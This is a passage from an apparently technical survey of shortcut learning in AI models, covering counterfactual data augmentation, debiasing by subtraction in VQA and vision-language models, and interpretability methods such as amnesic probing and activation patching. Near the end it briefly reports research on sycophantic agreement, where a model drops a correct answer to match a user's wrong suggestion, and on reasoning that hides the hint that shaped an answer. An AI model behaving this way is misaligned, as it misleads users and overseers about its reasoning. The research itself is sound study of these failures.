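- Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points.
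- Warning the models that some images had unrealistic counts also raised it by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.
- Letting four of the models reason before answering raised it by 3.8 points.
- Increasing the weight that 14 open-weight models gave to the relevant image region raised it by 3.3 points. This used hand-drawn boxes around the parts and the best of 12 settings for each model, so it is an optimistic figure.

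Replacing the animal's name in the question with a general word ("animal" instead of "parrot") made almost no difference. The models seem to recognize the animal in the picture and then recall its usual anatomy, which would explain why blurring the rest of the animal helps. The main scores come from models with reasoning switched off, and the reasoning test did not include either of the two closed models, so the results don't show how well the strongest systems would count if they reasoned at length.

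### Questions with opposite answers

In text, a pair can be split so that one member misleads the model about the other. This is the idea behind *CausalFlip*, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect by Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*. One of its examples concerns umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season, which causes both:

- Do umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon? No.
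- Does the monsoon cause both umbrella sales and traffic jams? Yes.

One question goes into the training data and the other into the test. A model that answers by finding the most similar training question will copy the wrong answer. The benchmark also includes triples such as typing practice, typing speed and the week of the city budget, to stop models from learning that the answer to the first form of question is always "no". Practice increases speed and the budget is unrelated to both, so the answers are reversed.

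There are three sets of questions. The confounder set is built around cases like the monsoon. In the chain set, one event causes a second, which causes a third. In the collider set, two events independently cause a third. Each set also includes the reversed cases. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in several ways and tested it on 1,000 questions from each set:

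| Training method | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning, then answer | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning gradually dropped from the training objective | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

The scores don't really support Wang and colleagues' explanation that answer-only training gave poor results because the model relied on similar wording. A model that always copied the answer of the matching training question would score close to zero, not 52–66%. Training on answers alone barely changed the model's performance, so the simplest reading is that it learned little about cause and effect.

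The gains from written reasoning are large, but the comparison is uneven because the reasoning gave the model much more information in training than a "yes" or "no" does. The reasoning came from the causal graph behind each question, and a typical step stated that no causal path runs from one event to the other. At test time the model saw only the question, so it had learned something that carried over to the matching question with the opposite answer. It is hard to tell from these scores whether it had learned causal reasoning in general or a way to recognize the few graphs in the benchmark.

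Another test added irrelevant sentences before the reasoning steps during training. Average accuracy fell by 16.1 points for the model trained on full reasoning and by 9.2 points for the model trained with the reasoning gradually removed from the objective. The second method removes the earliest words first, so it removed the irrelevant sentences before the reasoning steps. Its smaller drop in accuracy may therefore be due more to this order than to better causal reasoning.

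### Training on texts edited by people

If edited examples can expose a shortcut, training on them might remove it. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from three stars out of ten to eight. Workers spent about five minutes editing each review.

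Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data. It breaks the correlation between the label and the features of the text that the workers leave unchanged. Horror films got worse reviews in the original data, so "horror" predicted a negative label. An edited horror review is still about a horror film but has the opposite label. Once both versions are in the training data, the word appears equally often with each label and no longer helps predict it.

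The results were striking for simple models. The linear model below (a support vector machine) adds up a weight for each word:

| Training data | Linear model, original reviews | Linear model, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

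Adding edited reviews to the training data improved the linear model's performance on edited reviews, while doubling the number of ordinary reviews hardly helped. BERT had much less trouble with edited reviews to begin with. Both models scored a point or two lower on ordinary reviews when trained with the edits than when trained on an equal amount of original data.

A model trained with edited reviews may score well on other edited reviews partly because it has learned how the workers edit. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Results on other kinds of text are better evidence, and the edits helped there too. BERT trained with the edits reached 85.1% on Amazon reviews and 82.9% on Twitter posts, compared with 80.0% and 79.3% when trained on an equal number of original reviews.

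For NLI, however, counterfactual edits were no more useful than ordinary examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared three training sets for RoBERTa: 1,700 original SNLI examples, the same examples with their edits (8,300 in all), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. On MNLI, the set with edits gave better results than the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than the 8,300 ordinary examples. If editing a sentence takes a worker as long as writing a new one, as earlier research suggested, there is no clear reason to pay for edits.

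Huang and colleagues also found less variety in the edited set, which had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences against 60,200 in the ordinary one, as one would expect when workers change as little as possible. On one challenge set, models trained on the edited data did worse even than those trained on the 1,700 originals. That set adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces negation words without changing the meaning.

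*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how counterfactual edits can do harm. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis correctly mentions two children eating. An annotator changes "eating" to "drinking", which changes the label from entailment to contradiction. The number "two" now appears once with each label, as an irrelevant word would. A model trained on such examples would learn to check the verb and ignore the number. It would then fail when a hypothesis mentions three children eating.

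The mechanism that removes a spurious word therefore also removes every valid feature that the editors left unchanged. Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that if the edited features carry too little of the valid information, the trained model is worse than one trained without edits.

They found the same pattern in real data. They trained RoBERTa on one kind of edit at a time, with 1,400 SNLI examples in each training set, and tested it on other kinds. A model trained on inserted words scored 79.3% on insertions, but 67.8% on replaced words and 55.0% on added or removed negations. A model trained on ordinary SNLI examples scored 75.2% on replaced words and 69.3% on negations. Mixing in more kinds of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 improved accuracy on MNLI. The advantage disappeared with more data, and above about 2,000 examples ordinary SNLI worked better.

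The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut, the association between negation and contradiction. Workers who had to write a contradiction often added a negation, as SNLI's original annotators had. On MNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edits, compared with 63.3% after training on ordinary examples.

These findings are consistent with the gains on film reviews. The opinion in a long review appears in many places, and the worker has to change most of them, so few valid features remain unedited. In a short hypothesis, changing one word is often enough to change the label. This probably explains much of the difference in results, though none of these experiments tested it directly.

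### Edits written by language models

Language models make edits much cheaper and can make them more varied. An early example was *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), which allowed looser rewriting than the crowd workers' minimal changes. Models trained on its examples were more accurate than those trained on the human edits on most tests with other kinds of text, but less accurate on tests that people had edited.

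Recent results show clear improvements, mostly on test pairs that resemble the training pairs. When Román Jaimes continued training the NLI model on machine-edited pairs, the share of test pairs in which it labeled both examples correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Training on those pairs alone reduced accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%, because the model partly lost what it had learned earlier. Adding a fresh sample of ordinary examples in each round kept SNLI accuracy at 88.4% with the same gain on pairs. But the training and test pairs were generated by the same procedure, starting from the same kind of cue. Without a test on other data, the result does not resolve Huang and colleagues' objection.

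Training on counterfactual edits works better when the edits are checked first. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies a task in which a model judges the opinion about one aspect of a product or service. Accuracy on counterfactual test pairs was 62.8% without edits in training, 68.7% with edits from a simple prompt and 74.6% with validated edits. Ordinary accuracy rose much less, from 87.2% to 88.4% with the validated edits.

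A single request to a language model often doesn't produce a usable edit. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter model to edit news articles so that a BERT classifier would assign them a different topic. The model succeeded 41.6% of the time with a simple prompt and 90.0% when it could revise its attempts using its own written feedback. They report that training on the resulting edits improved both accuracy and robustness.

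An edit counts as successful here if it changes the classifier's prediction, even if the correct label stays the same. It could succeed by triggering the classifier's own shortcut, for instance by inserting "nobody" into a hypothesis. If that text is added to the training data with the new label, it teaches the shortcut again. Edits meant for training therefore need their true labels judged independently of the classifier under study.

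The coverage problem also occurs across languages. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), adding edits in all the studied languages generally made models more robust on one task, whereas adding only English edits usually made multilingual models less robust.

Some methods add pairs of examples that teach a model what to ignore. Companies train language models partly with a reward model, which scores answers so that training can favor the better ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to improve or worsen one quality of an answer, such as its factual accuracy. The rewrite may also make the answer longer, so the reward model could learn to score longer answers higher. To prevent this, the method attaches some pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. Since neither answer addresses the new question, the reward model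 learns to ignore their difference in length.

Edits can also guide training without becoming training examples. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns their tests had confirmed to reweight the original data, and trained BERT alongside a simple model whose only inputs were those patterns. Accuracy rose by 12.6 points to 65.0% on HANS, a test in which hypotheses reuse the premise's words without necessarily following from it. Accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. This method avoids training a model on the quirks of edited text, but it can only address shortcuts that the earlier steps found.

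### Generating counterfactual images

A person or a language model can replace a word fairly cleanly, but changing one feature of a photograph is harder because it may involve thousands of pixels. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) automatically built matching pairs of images and captions, and adding 20,892 of these examples to the training data made a model better at matching images with captions. Keeping only the examples that people had labeled correctly made little difference, so some bad edits seem to do little harm in training.

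*Counterfactual Generative Networks*, by Sauer and Geiger (2021), splits the generation of an image into three parts. One network produces the object's shape as a mask, another its texture and a third the background. For each pixel, the program then computes

image = mask × texture + (1 − mask) × background

where the mask is close to 1 inside the object and close to 0 outside it. During training all three networks receive the same class, such as "ostrich". Afterwards each can receive a different one, which gives an ostrich with a strawberry's texture on an ocean background. If every such image has the label of its shape, texture and background no longer predict the label, and a classifier trained on these images has less reason to use them.

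Sauer and Geiger found that this greatly improved accuracy on handwritten digits whose colors matched their labels in training but not in the test. But someone must choose the three parts in advance, so the method would not separate a hospital's marker from a lung shadow unless its designers had given the marker its own network.

It also starts from random noise that the program draws, so the noise behind each generated image is known. For a photograph of a real object or a scan of a real patient, the noise must be inferred, which is the first of the three steps in the standard counterfactual method.

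Deep structural causal models do this with neural networks. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker introduced them in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) and applied them to brain scans. The analyst supplies a causal graph in which, for example, age affects brain volume and brain volume affects the scan. Neural networks then learn the equations for these effects from data.

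Suppose the learned equation for brain volume in milliliters were

Volume = 1,200 − 4 × Age + U

and a 60-year-old patient had a volume of 1,000. (These numbers are invented.) The three steps then give U = 40 and, had the patient been 80, a volume of 920.

The scan needs more work because its noise has many dimensions. An encoder network estimates a compact code z for whatever the listed variables do not explain, such as the shape of the skull. A decoder predicts each pixel from the code and the volume, and the difference between the real and predicted pixel is kept as a remainder:

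pixel = μ(z, Volume) + σ(z, Volume) × remainder

Here μ is the predicted value and σ is the typical size of the error. To generate the counterfactual scan, the program keeps the code and the remainder, changes the volume from 1,000 to 920 and runs the decoder again. The same approach could change the hospital in a chest X-ray while keeping the patient, giving a minimal pair for testing a diagnostic network.

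### When is a generated counterfactual right?

Even a model that reproduces its training data perfectly can give the wrong counterfactual. Data determine the answer only under further assumptions. For a single measured quantity such as brain volume, the following are enough:

- The causal graph is right.
- No unobserved factor affects both the variable being changed and the noise.
- One number represents all the noise, and a higher value of it always means a higher outcome, whatever the values of the causes.

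Under these conditions a case keeps its rank. A patient whose brain volume is at the 90th percentile for 60-year-olds would be at the 90th percentile for 80-year-olds. In symbols, if Fₓ(y) is the share of cases with X = x whose outcome is at most y, the counterfactual outcome under x′ is

y′ = Fₓ′⁻¹(Fₓ(y))

Every term on the right can be estimated from data. The third condition also decides between the two equations in the earlier example, which no experiment could tell apart. In Y = 2X + (1 − 2X)U, increasing the noise U raises Y when X = 0 and lowers it when X = 1, which violates the condition. That leaves Y = 2X + U, which gives the answer 1. Data cannot show that the condition holds, so an analyst has to argue for it from knowledge of the subject.

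Images fail the third condition because their noise has many dimensions. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) prove in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* that with such noise, data do not in general determine the counterfactual, even with the correct causal graph and no hidden confounders.

An example with chest X-rays shows why. Suppose shadows are equally common in the left and right lung, and occur independently of each other and of the marker. One model changes only the marker, while another also swaps the two lungs' shadows. Both produce the same distribution of images for each marker, so no amount of data would show which is right. Anyone looking at the edited X-ray would reject the second model, but only because they already know that markers do not move shadows.

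Since nobody has the true counterfactual image to compare with, Monteiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) proposed three checks in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*:

- Composition: setting a variable to the value it already has should leave the image unchanged.
- Reversibility: changing a variable and then changing it back should restore the original image.
- Effectiveness: after a change, the image should show the new value.

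Each check catches a different failure. A program that returns every image untouched passes the first two and fails the third. One that ignores the patient's X-ray and draws a new one with the requested marker passes the third and fails the first. The third check, effectiveness, usually relies on a separate classifier to measure whether the change worked, and that classifier can have shortcuts of its own.

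The lung-exchanging model passes all three tests. Setting the marker to its current value does nothing, changing it and then changing it back restores the shadows, and the requested marker always appears. Every structural causal model satisfies these three properties, so testing for them can reveal a faulty generator but cannot identify the right one among several consistent models.

How much this matters depends on what the edited X-ray is for. A shadow in the other lung is still a sign of pneumonia, so the image would keep its correct label and could safely go into a training set. But it would be a poor test of whether the network relies on the marker. If the prediction changed, an analyst could not tell whether the network had responded to the marker or to the shadow's new position. Pasting a different marker over the old one avoids this problem because the analyst knows exactly which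 pixels changed.

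## Can the effect of a shortcut be subtracted from a prediction?

Editing inputs can expose a shortcut, and training on the edited inputs can weaken the model's reliance on it. Another approach leaves the training data unchanged, estimates how much of a prediction's score comes from the shortcut, and subtracts that amount before the model chooses its answer.

Researchers have developed a way to subtract a shortcut's effect in visual question answering (VQA), where a model receives an image and a question and picks an answer from a fixed list. In an early VQA dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to about 40% of questions about sports, and "yes" to almost 90% of questions beginning "Do you see a". A model could therefore do well on such questions without using the image. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2021) treats this reliance on the question alone as a causal effect that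 can be calculated and removed.

### Direct and indirect effects

Their causal graph describes the model's computation:

- Question → Knowledge ← Image
- Knowledge → Answer
- Question → Answer
- Image → Answer

Knowledge is what the model works out from the question and image together, and it acts as a mediator between them and the answer. Suppose a photograph shows green bananas and the question is what color they are. Most bananas in the training data are yellow, so the direct arrow from Question to Answer favors "yellow". The evidence for "green" has to come through Knowledge.

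Let Z(q, v, k) be an answer's score given question q, image v and knowledge k, and let an asterisk mark an input that the analyst has blocked. Niu and colleagues use three effects:

- Total effect: Z(q, v, k) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*). This is the difference that the question and image make together.
- Natural direct effect of the question: Z(q, v\*, k\*) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*). This is the difference the question makes by itself, with the other paths blocked.
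- Total indirect effect: the total effect minus the natural direct effect, which leaves Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v\*, k\*).

The model then picks the answer with the largest total indirect effect. The calculation is counterfactual because the question is present on one path and absent on another, which could never happen with a real question. In a network it is easy to arrange, and there is no hidden noise to infer. (The same definitions apply when the mediator is an activation inside the network.)

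To make the paths separable, Niu and colleagues build the model from three branches. One sees only the question, one only the image, and one sees both. Each gives every candidate answer a number, called zq, zv and zk respectively, and the better of their two formulas for fusing the numbers is

score = log σ(zq + zv + zk), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training optimizes the fused score and both single-input branches to predict the right answer. The question-only branch can do this only by learning which answers usually go with which questions.

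### The green bananas

The invented numbers below leave out the image-only branch and set blocked inputs to 0. "Tuesday" stands for any answer that makes no sense.

| Answer | zq | zk | Ordinary score | Score with knowledge blocked | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3 | 1 | −0.018 | −0.049 | 0.030 |
| Green | 0 | 2.5 | −0.079 | −0.693 | 0.614 |
| Tuesday | −5 | 0.7 | −4.313 | −5.007 | 0.693 |

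Yellow has the highest ordinary score. Subtraction puts green well ahead of yellow, as intended, but "Tuesday" beats them both.

This happens because log σ is almost flat for large positive numbers and has a slope of nearly 1 for large negative ones. "Yellow" starts on the flat part, so its evidence of 1 adds only 0.030. "Tuesday" starts on the steep part and gains nearly all of its 0.7. Niu and colleagues wanted to keep the useful part of the question, such as the fact that "what color" calls for a color. But with this formula, an answer with some evidence in its favor scores higher the *less* the question supports it. A trained model can avoid this if its combined branch gives "Tuesday" a number below the blocked value, since the subtraction then penalizes nonsense answers most, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

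Older methods such as RUBi also train a question-only branch but discard it afterwards. The *Supplementary Materials for “Counterfactual VQA”* show that this amounts to using the natural indirect effect, which blocks the question's direct path in both terms: Z(q\*, k) − Z(q\*, k\*). In the banana example, this ranks the answers correctly, with green at 0.614, yellow at 0.380 and "Tuesday" at 0.290. Yet switching RUBi to the total indirect effect raised its accuracy from 47.11% to 54.69% on the benchmark that everyone in this field was using, so it matters how that benchmark works.

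### A test with different answer frequencies

The benchmark, VQA-CP v2, divides its questions so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. If "yes" is the common answer to some type of question in training, it may be rare in the test. Niu and colleagues reported these accuracies for one of their base models:

| Model | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
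| Base model | 38.46% | 42.85% | 12.81% | 43.20% |
| Three branches in training, only the combined one in the test | 48.27% | 74.60% | 20.96% | 41.96% |
| Three branches, with subtraction | 55.05% | 90.61% | 21.50% | 45.61% |

More than half of the overall gain came from training with the additional branches, before any subtraction. Most of the further gain from subtraction came from yes/no questions. The final score on "other" questions, which ask about things like colors and brands, was only 2.4 points above the base model's.

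If the model had become much better at using images, the "other" questions should have improved more than that. Yes/no questions are special because there are only two plausible answers, so pushing down the one that was common in training automatically raises the one that is common in the test. The supplementary materials contain a useful check, a set of 8,000 questions held out from the training data, where the usual answers are still the usual ones. There the same model got only 66.24% of yes/no questions right, compared with 90.61% in the test. A model that had stopped relying on answer frequencies should do about equally well on both. This one seems to have learned to bet against them. (On number questions it scored 44.98% on the held-out set and 21.50% in the test, so there it still seems to bet *with* them.)

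Teney, Kafle and colleagues had already raised this objection to VQA-CP in general in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020). They found that almost all published methods were designed to perform well on VQA-CP's particular test set, and called this a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people aim for it.

In *A Robust Dual-debiasing VQA Model based on Counterfactual Causal Effect*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2024) added a branch made from the training frequencies of answers to each type of question, and subtracted its effect as well. On VQA-CP, accuracy on number questions rose from 13.03% to 45.74%, "other" questions gained about one point, and overall accuracy reached 59.12%. Subtracting only the frequency branch gave almost the same overall accuracy, 58.93%, but accuracy on the ordinary VQA v2 benchmark was 49.96%, against 63.48% for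 the base model. Song and colleagues take the lower VQA v2 scores as a sign that the base model had memorized the bias, but a 13-point fall looks to me more like overcorrection than better use of images. The full method's accuracy fell less, to 61.01%, which suggests that the two branches partly offset each other.

### What counts as a missing input

A network cannot take "no image" as input, so researchers must choose what a blocked branch outputs. Niu and colleagues assumed that a model without information would guess at random, and gave every answer the same constant, c. The results depend heavily on this choice. When the blocked values instead followed the answers' frequencies in the training data, accuracy was 38.06%, no better than the base model's. Accuracy was 27.52% with a separate, freely learned value for each answer.

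According to the supplementary materials, subtraction stops working if the constant c is very high or very low. The banana example supports this only for high values. With a blocked value of 10, the question-only score is close to 0 for every answer, so yellow wins again. With −10, the subtraction becomes harsher, and green's lead over yellow grows from 0.58 to 2.94. Niu and colleagues set c by making the question-only distribution about as sharp as the full one. This is a sensible way to avoid both extremes, but it is a choice about how much to subtract and does not follow from the causal graph.

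### Visual contrastive decoding

Current vision-language models write free text and have no separate question-only branch. They still lean on what usually goes together, as when the models in CounterCount gave a four-eared rabbit two ears. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), introduced in 2023, runs the same model twice for each token, once with the real image v and once with a noisy copy v\*. If L is the score the model gives a token, the new score is

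(1 + α) × L(v, q) − α × L(v\*, q) = L(v, q) + α × [L(v, q) − L(v\*, q)]

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* that the term in square brackets is the total indirect effect from *Counterfactual VQA*. VCD adds this term, weighted by α, to the ordinary score instead of replacing the score with it.

Keeping the ordinary score helps prevent nonsense answers. If L were zq + zk, yellow and green would tie at 5 when α is 1, green would win at any higher α, and "Tuesday" would score below green at every α. Real models are less predictable than this example, so VCD also has a plausibility constraint, which discards every token whose ordinary probability is below some fraction of the top token's, often 10%. With the original banana scores, this constraint would remove "Tuesday", whose probability is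 about 1% of yellow's, and keep green.

Tang and colleagues extend VCD into a method called self-critical inference. It averages over several damaged images, such as a black one and a noisy one. It also runs the real image with reworded prompts and takes each token's highest score across the wordings. To test the method, they collected the questions on which a given model was fragile from a pool of 13,251 questions. A model was fragile on a question if it gave the same wrong answer with and without the image's content, or if rewording the prompt changed its answer.

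| Model, on its own fragile questions | Ordinary | VCD | Self-critical, seven runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 18.75% | 27.89% | 34.92% |
| Qwen2-VL | 14.52% | 23.12% | 31.72% |

These gains result partly from how the test questions were chosen. They are questions that a model gets wrong, so almost any change to the answers will help, and they were chosen using the same kinds of damaged images and reworded prompts that the method uses. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and also tested each model on the other's fragile questions. With five runs, LLaVA-NeXT went from 32.86% to 36.56% and Qwen2-VL from 60.31% to 62.78%. On the full set of questions, the gains were 0.3 and 0.4 points. Seven runs take about two and a half times as long as one, even when they are processed together.

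### Does the subtraction remove the right thing?

VCD's reputation rests largely on its improvements on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a named object is in an image. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) called these improvements highly misleading in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) then measured how the subtraction affects individual answers.

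They took the questions to which LLaVA-1.5, a small open-weight model, had answered "yes". This answer was wrong in 257 cases, where the object was absent, and right in 3,453, where it was present. A useful correction would push the wrong answers towards "no". VCD pushed 96.5% of them further towards "yes", by an average of 3.32 on the log-odds scale, compared with 3.60 for the right answers. The size of the push hardly distinguished the two groups (an AUC of 0.523). One reason is that the model's output for the noisy image still partly depends on whether the object is there, so subtracting that output largely cancels this information.

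A push towards "yes" can raise accuracy if a model says "no" too often. Bendre and colleagues replaced the whole calculation with a constant added to every "yes" score. The best constant gave 86.86% accuracy on POPE, against 85.49% for the unmodified model, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. They chose it on the test questions, which inflates its accuracy, but tuning one number on 9,000 questions can't cause much overfitting.

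The gains in image captions came from another source. When LLaVA-1.5 sampled its words at random, 57.4% of its captions mentioned an object that wasn't there. VCD lowered this to 57.2%, while the plausibility constraint without subtraction lowered it to 53.4%. Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, lowered it to 50.0%.

This is strong evidence against VCD, but not against every form of subtraction. Subtraction lowers an absent object's score relative to a real one's only if the real object's score falls more when the model runs on the damaged input. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this condition directly with 2,000 images and five possible objects for each. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's results on questions with one right option.

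| What the second run changes | Questions where subtraction favors the right option | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second run | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Noise in the image (VCD) | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Misleading instruction (ICD) | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Only the least relevant image parts kept (SID) | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| Image representation altered using attention (AvisC) | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

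VCD usually moved the scores in the wrong direction, so applying it more strongly did more harm, while AvisC nearly always moved them in the right direction. On yes/no questions, AvisC also found more of the objects that were present (76.0%, up from 74.4%) and wrongly reported fewer absent ones (7.0%, down from 8.1%). VCD increased both rates, as a general bias towards answering "yes" would.

The accuracies in the table may still overstate what the better methods contribute. If the second run gave all five options the same score, subtracting it would add no information but would multiply the gaps between options by 1 + α. Because Chen and colleagues sampled the answers, the right option would be chosen more often wherever it was already ahead, and accuracy would rise. Greedy decoding would have the same effect without a second run, so it is the baseline these methods need to beat.

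### Subtracting context and background

Other recent methods try to isolate the misleading part of the input more precisely. Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, studied sarcasm in posts that combine text and an image. In their data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs often accompany sarcasm. They use a model to strip out the meaningful content, run the classifier on the leftover text alone and the leftover image alone, and subtract both predictions:

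corrected = p(text and image) − α × p(leftover image) − β × p(leftover text)

Subtraction raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL from 86.74% to 87.68% but tripled the computation for each prediction. Training the model to give the wrong label when it saw only leftovers, with no subtraction afterwards, reached 88.13% without the extra computation. The full system adds specialized copies of the model and a router that selects which copies to use for each post. It reached 88.42%, also with triple the computation.

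Wu and colleagues also report 92.40% with a perfect router, and see this as the system's potential. But that router's decisions depend on checking which inputs raise or lower the probability of the correct label, which nobody knows when the system is in use. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a better router could achieve.

For images, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, subtract the background's contribution in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Their method treats the patches that match none of the possible classes as background and combines them into a background-only representation. The corrected score for a class is

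score(image, class) − λ × score

This is a total direct effect, the change the object causes when the background stays the same. The method also blends the object's representation with those of other backgrounds and averages the results.

The method was tested on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, each on water and on land, and scored by its accuracy on the worst of the four groups. With one large version of CLIP, worst-group accuracy rose from 52.5% to 85.7%, and average accuracy rose from 75.7% to 90.7%. This result is more convincing than the ones on VQA-CP because a model cannot do well by always predicting the opposite of what the background suggests, since waterbirds on water would then become the worst group.

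A second test, with cars in urban and rural scenes, was less encouraging. The best variant raised accuracy from 82.0% to 89.6% on cars with their usual background and from 37.2% to 48.0% on cars with an unusual one. But the gap between the two accuracies shrank only from 44.8 points to 41.6, so most of the model's dependence on the background remained after the subtraction.

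## What can interventions on a network's internal activations establish?

Subtracting the background from CLIP's representation of a photograph changes numbers inside the network but not the photograph. Researchers can also read and overwrite any of a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A language model computes activations in layers, and at each layer every token has its own list of hundreds or thousands of them. Overwriting activations is an intervention on the model's causal graph, so it can test which internal steps an answer depends on.

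### Readable but unused

Probing is an older method that only reads the activations. It trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use that information.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested three small language models on multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one option. In cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint, a probe of the activations at the end of the reasoning identified the hinted option with more than 86% accuracy for two of the models. The probe stayed accurate when the model had chosen a different answer, so the hint leaves a trace in the activations whether or not the model follows it. When the hint affects the answer, it causes both the trace and the answer,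 so the two can correlate even if the trace has no effect on the answer.

A test of use has to change the activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from the activations of BERT and checked whether the network still worked:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property. Its weights define a direction w in the space of activations.
2. Remove the part of every activation h that lies along w. If w has length 1, the new activation is h − (h · w)w. With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), it is (0, 4).
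3. Train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common value.
4. Run the rest of the network on the edited activations.

They applied this to BERT's last layer, from which the network predicts each word. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common value) | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After random removal |
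|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe can easily find where phrases start from BERT's activations, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing part-of-speech information hurt performance a lot, and far more than the random control did, so BERT was using it. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT also needs information about grammatical relations, but the evidence for this is weaker because the procedure had to remove 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions was almost as destructive.

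The result for phrases holds only for the last layer, and BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can find. Removing one concept can also change unrelated parts of a text. Researchers can measure this side effect by regenerating the text with the same random draws.

### Measuring the effect through one component

Causal mediation analysis gives one component the value it would have had on a different input, without deleting anything. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kinds of effect as the work on visual question answering, with a neuron or attention head as the mediator.

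After "The nurse said that", the language model GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", it gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1.

The total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" is the relative change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect through one component, they kept "nurse" in the text but gave the component the value it had for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the text to "man" but kept the component at its value for "nurse".

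Part of the total effect, which Vig and colleagues treat as a measure of gender bias, comes from ordinary grammar. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse" would still have a total effect of about 12, because "he" is the usual pronoun for a man.

For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and changed "she" to "he". The model could continue with "was caring", which suggests the nurse, or "was screaming", which suggests the farmer. The small version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, and transferring the attention patterns of just 10 had as large an indirect effect as transferring all 144. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so a few strong heads could match the total for all of them.

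### Activation patching

Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, applies the same operation more widely by copying an activation from one run of the model into a second run, which then continues as usual. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the standard design, which pairs a clean run that gives the right answer with a corrupted run that doesn't. If copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one restores the right answer, that activation carries information the model needs.

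Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used patching to find where a user's opinion enters the computation. They chose science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong option, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". They moved the activations of the prompt's last token from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, and calculated

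recovery = (D_patched − D_opinion) / (D_plain − D_opinion)

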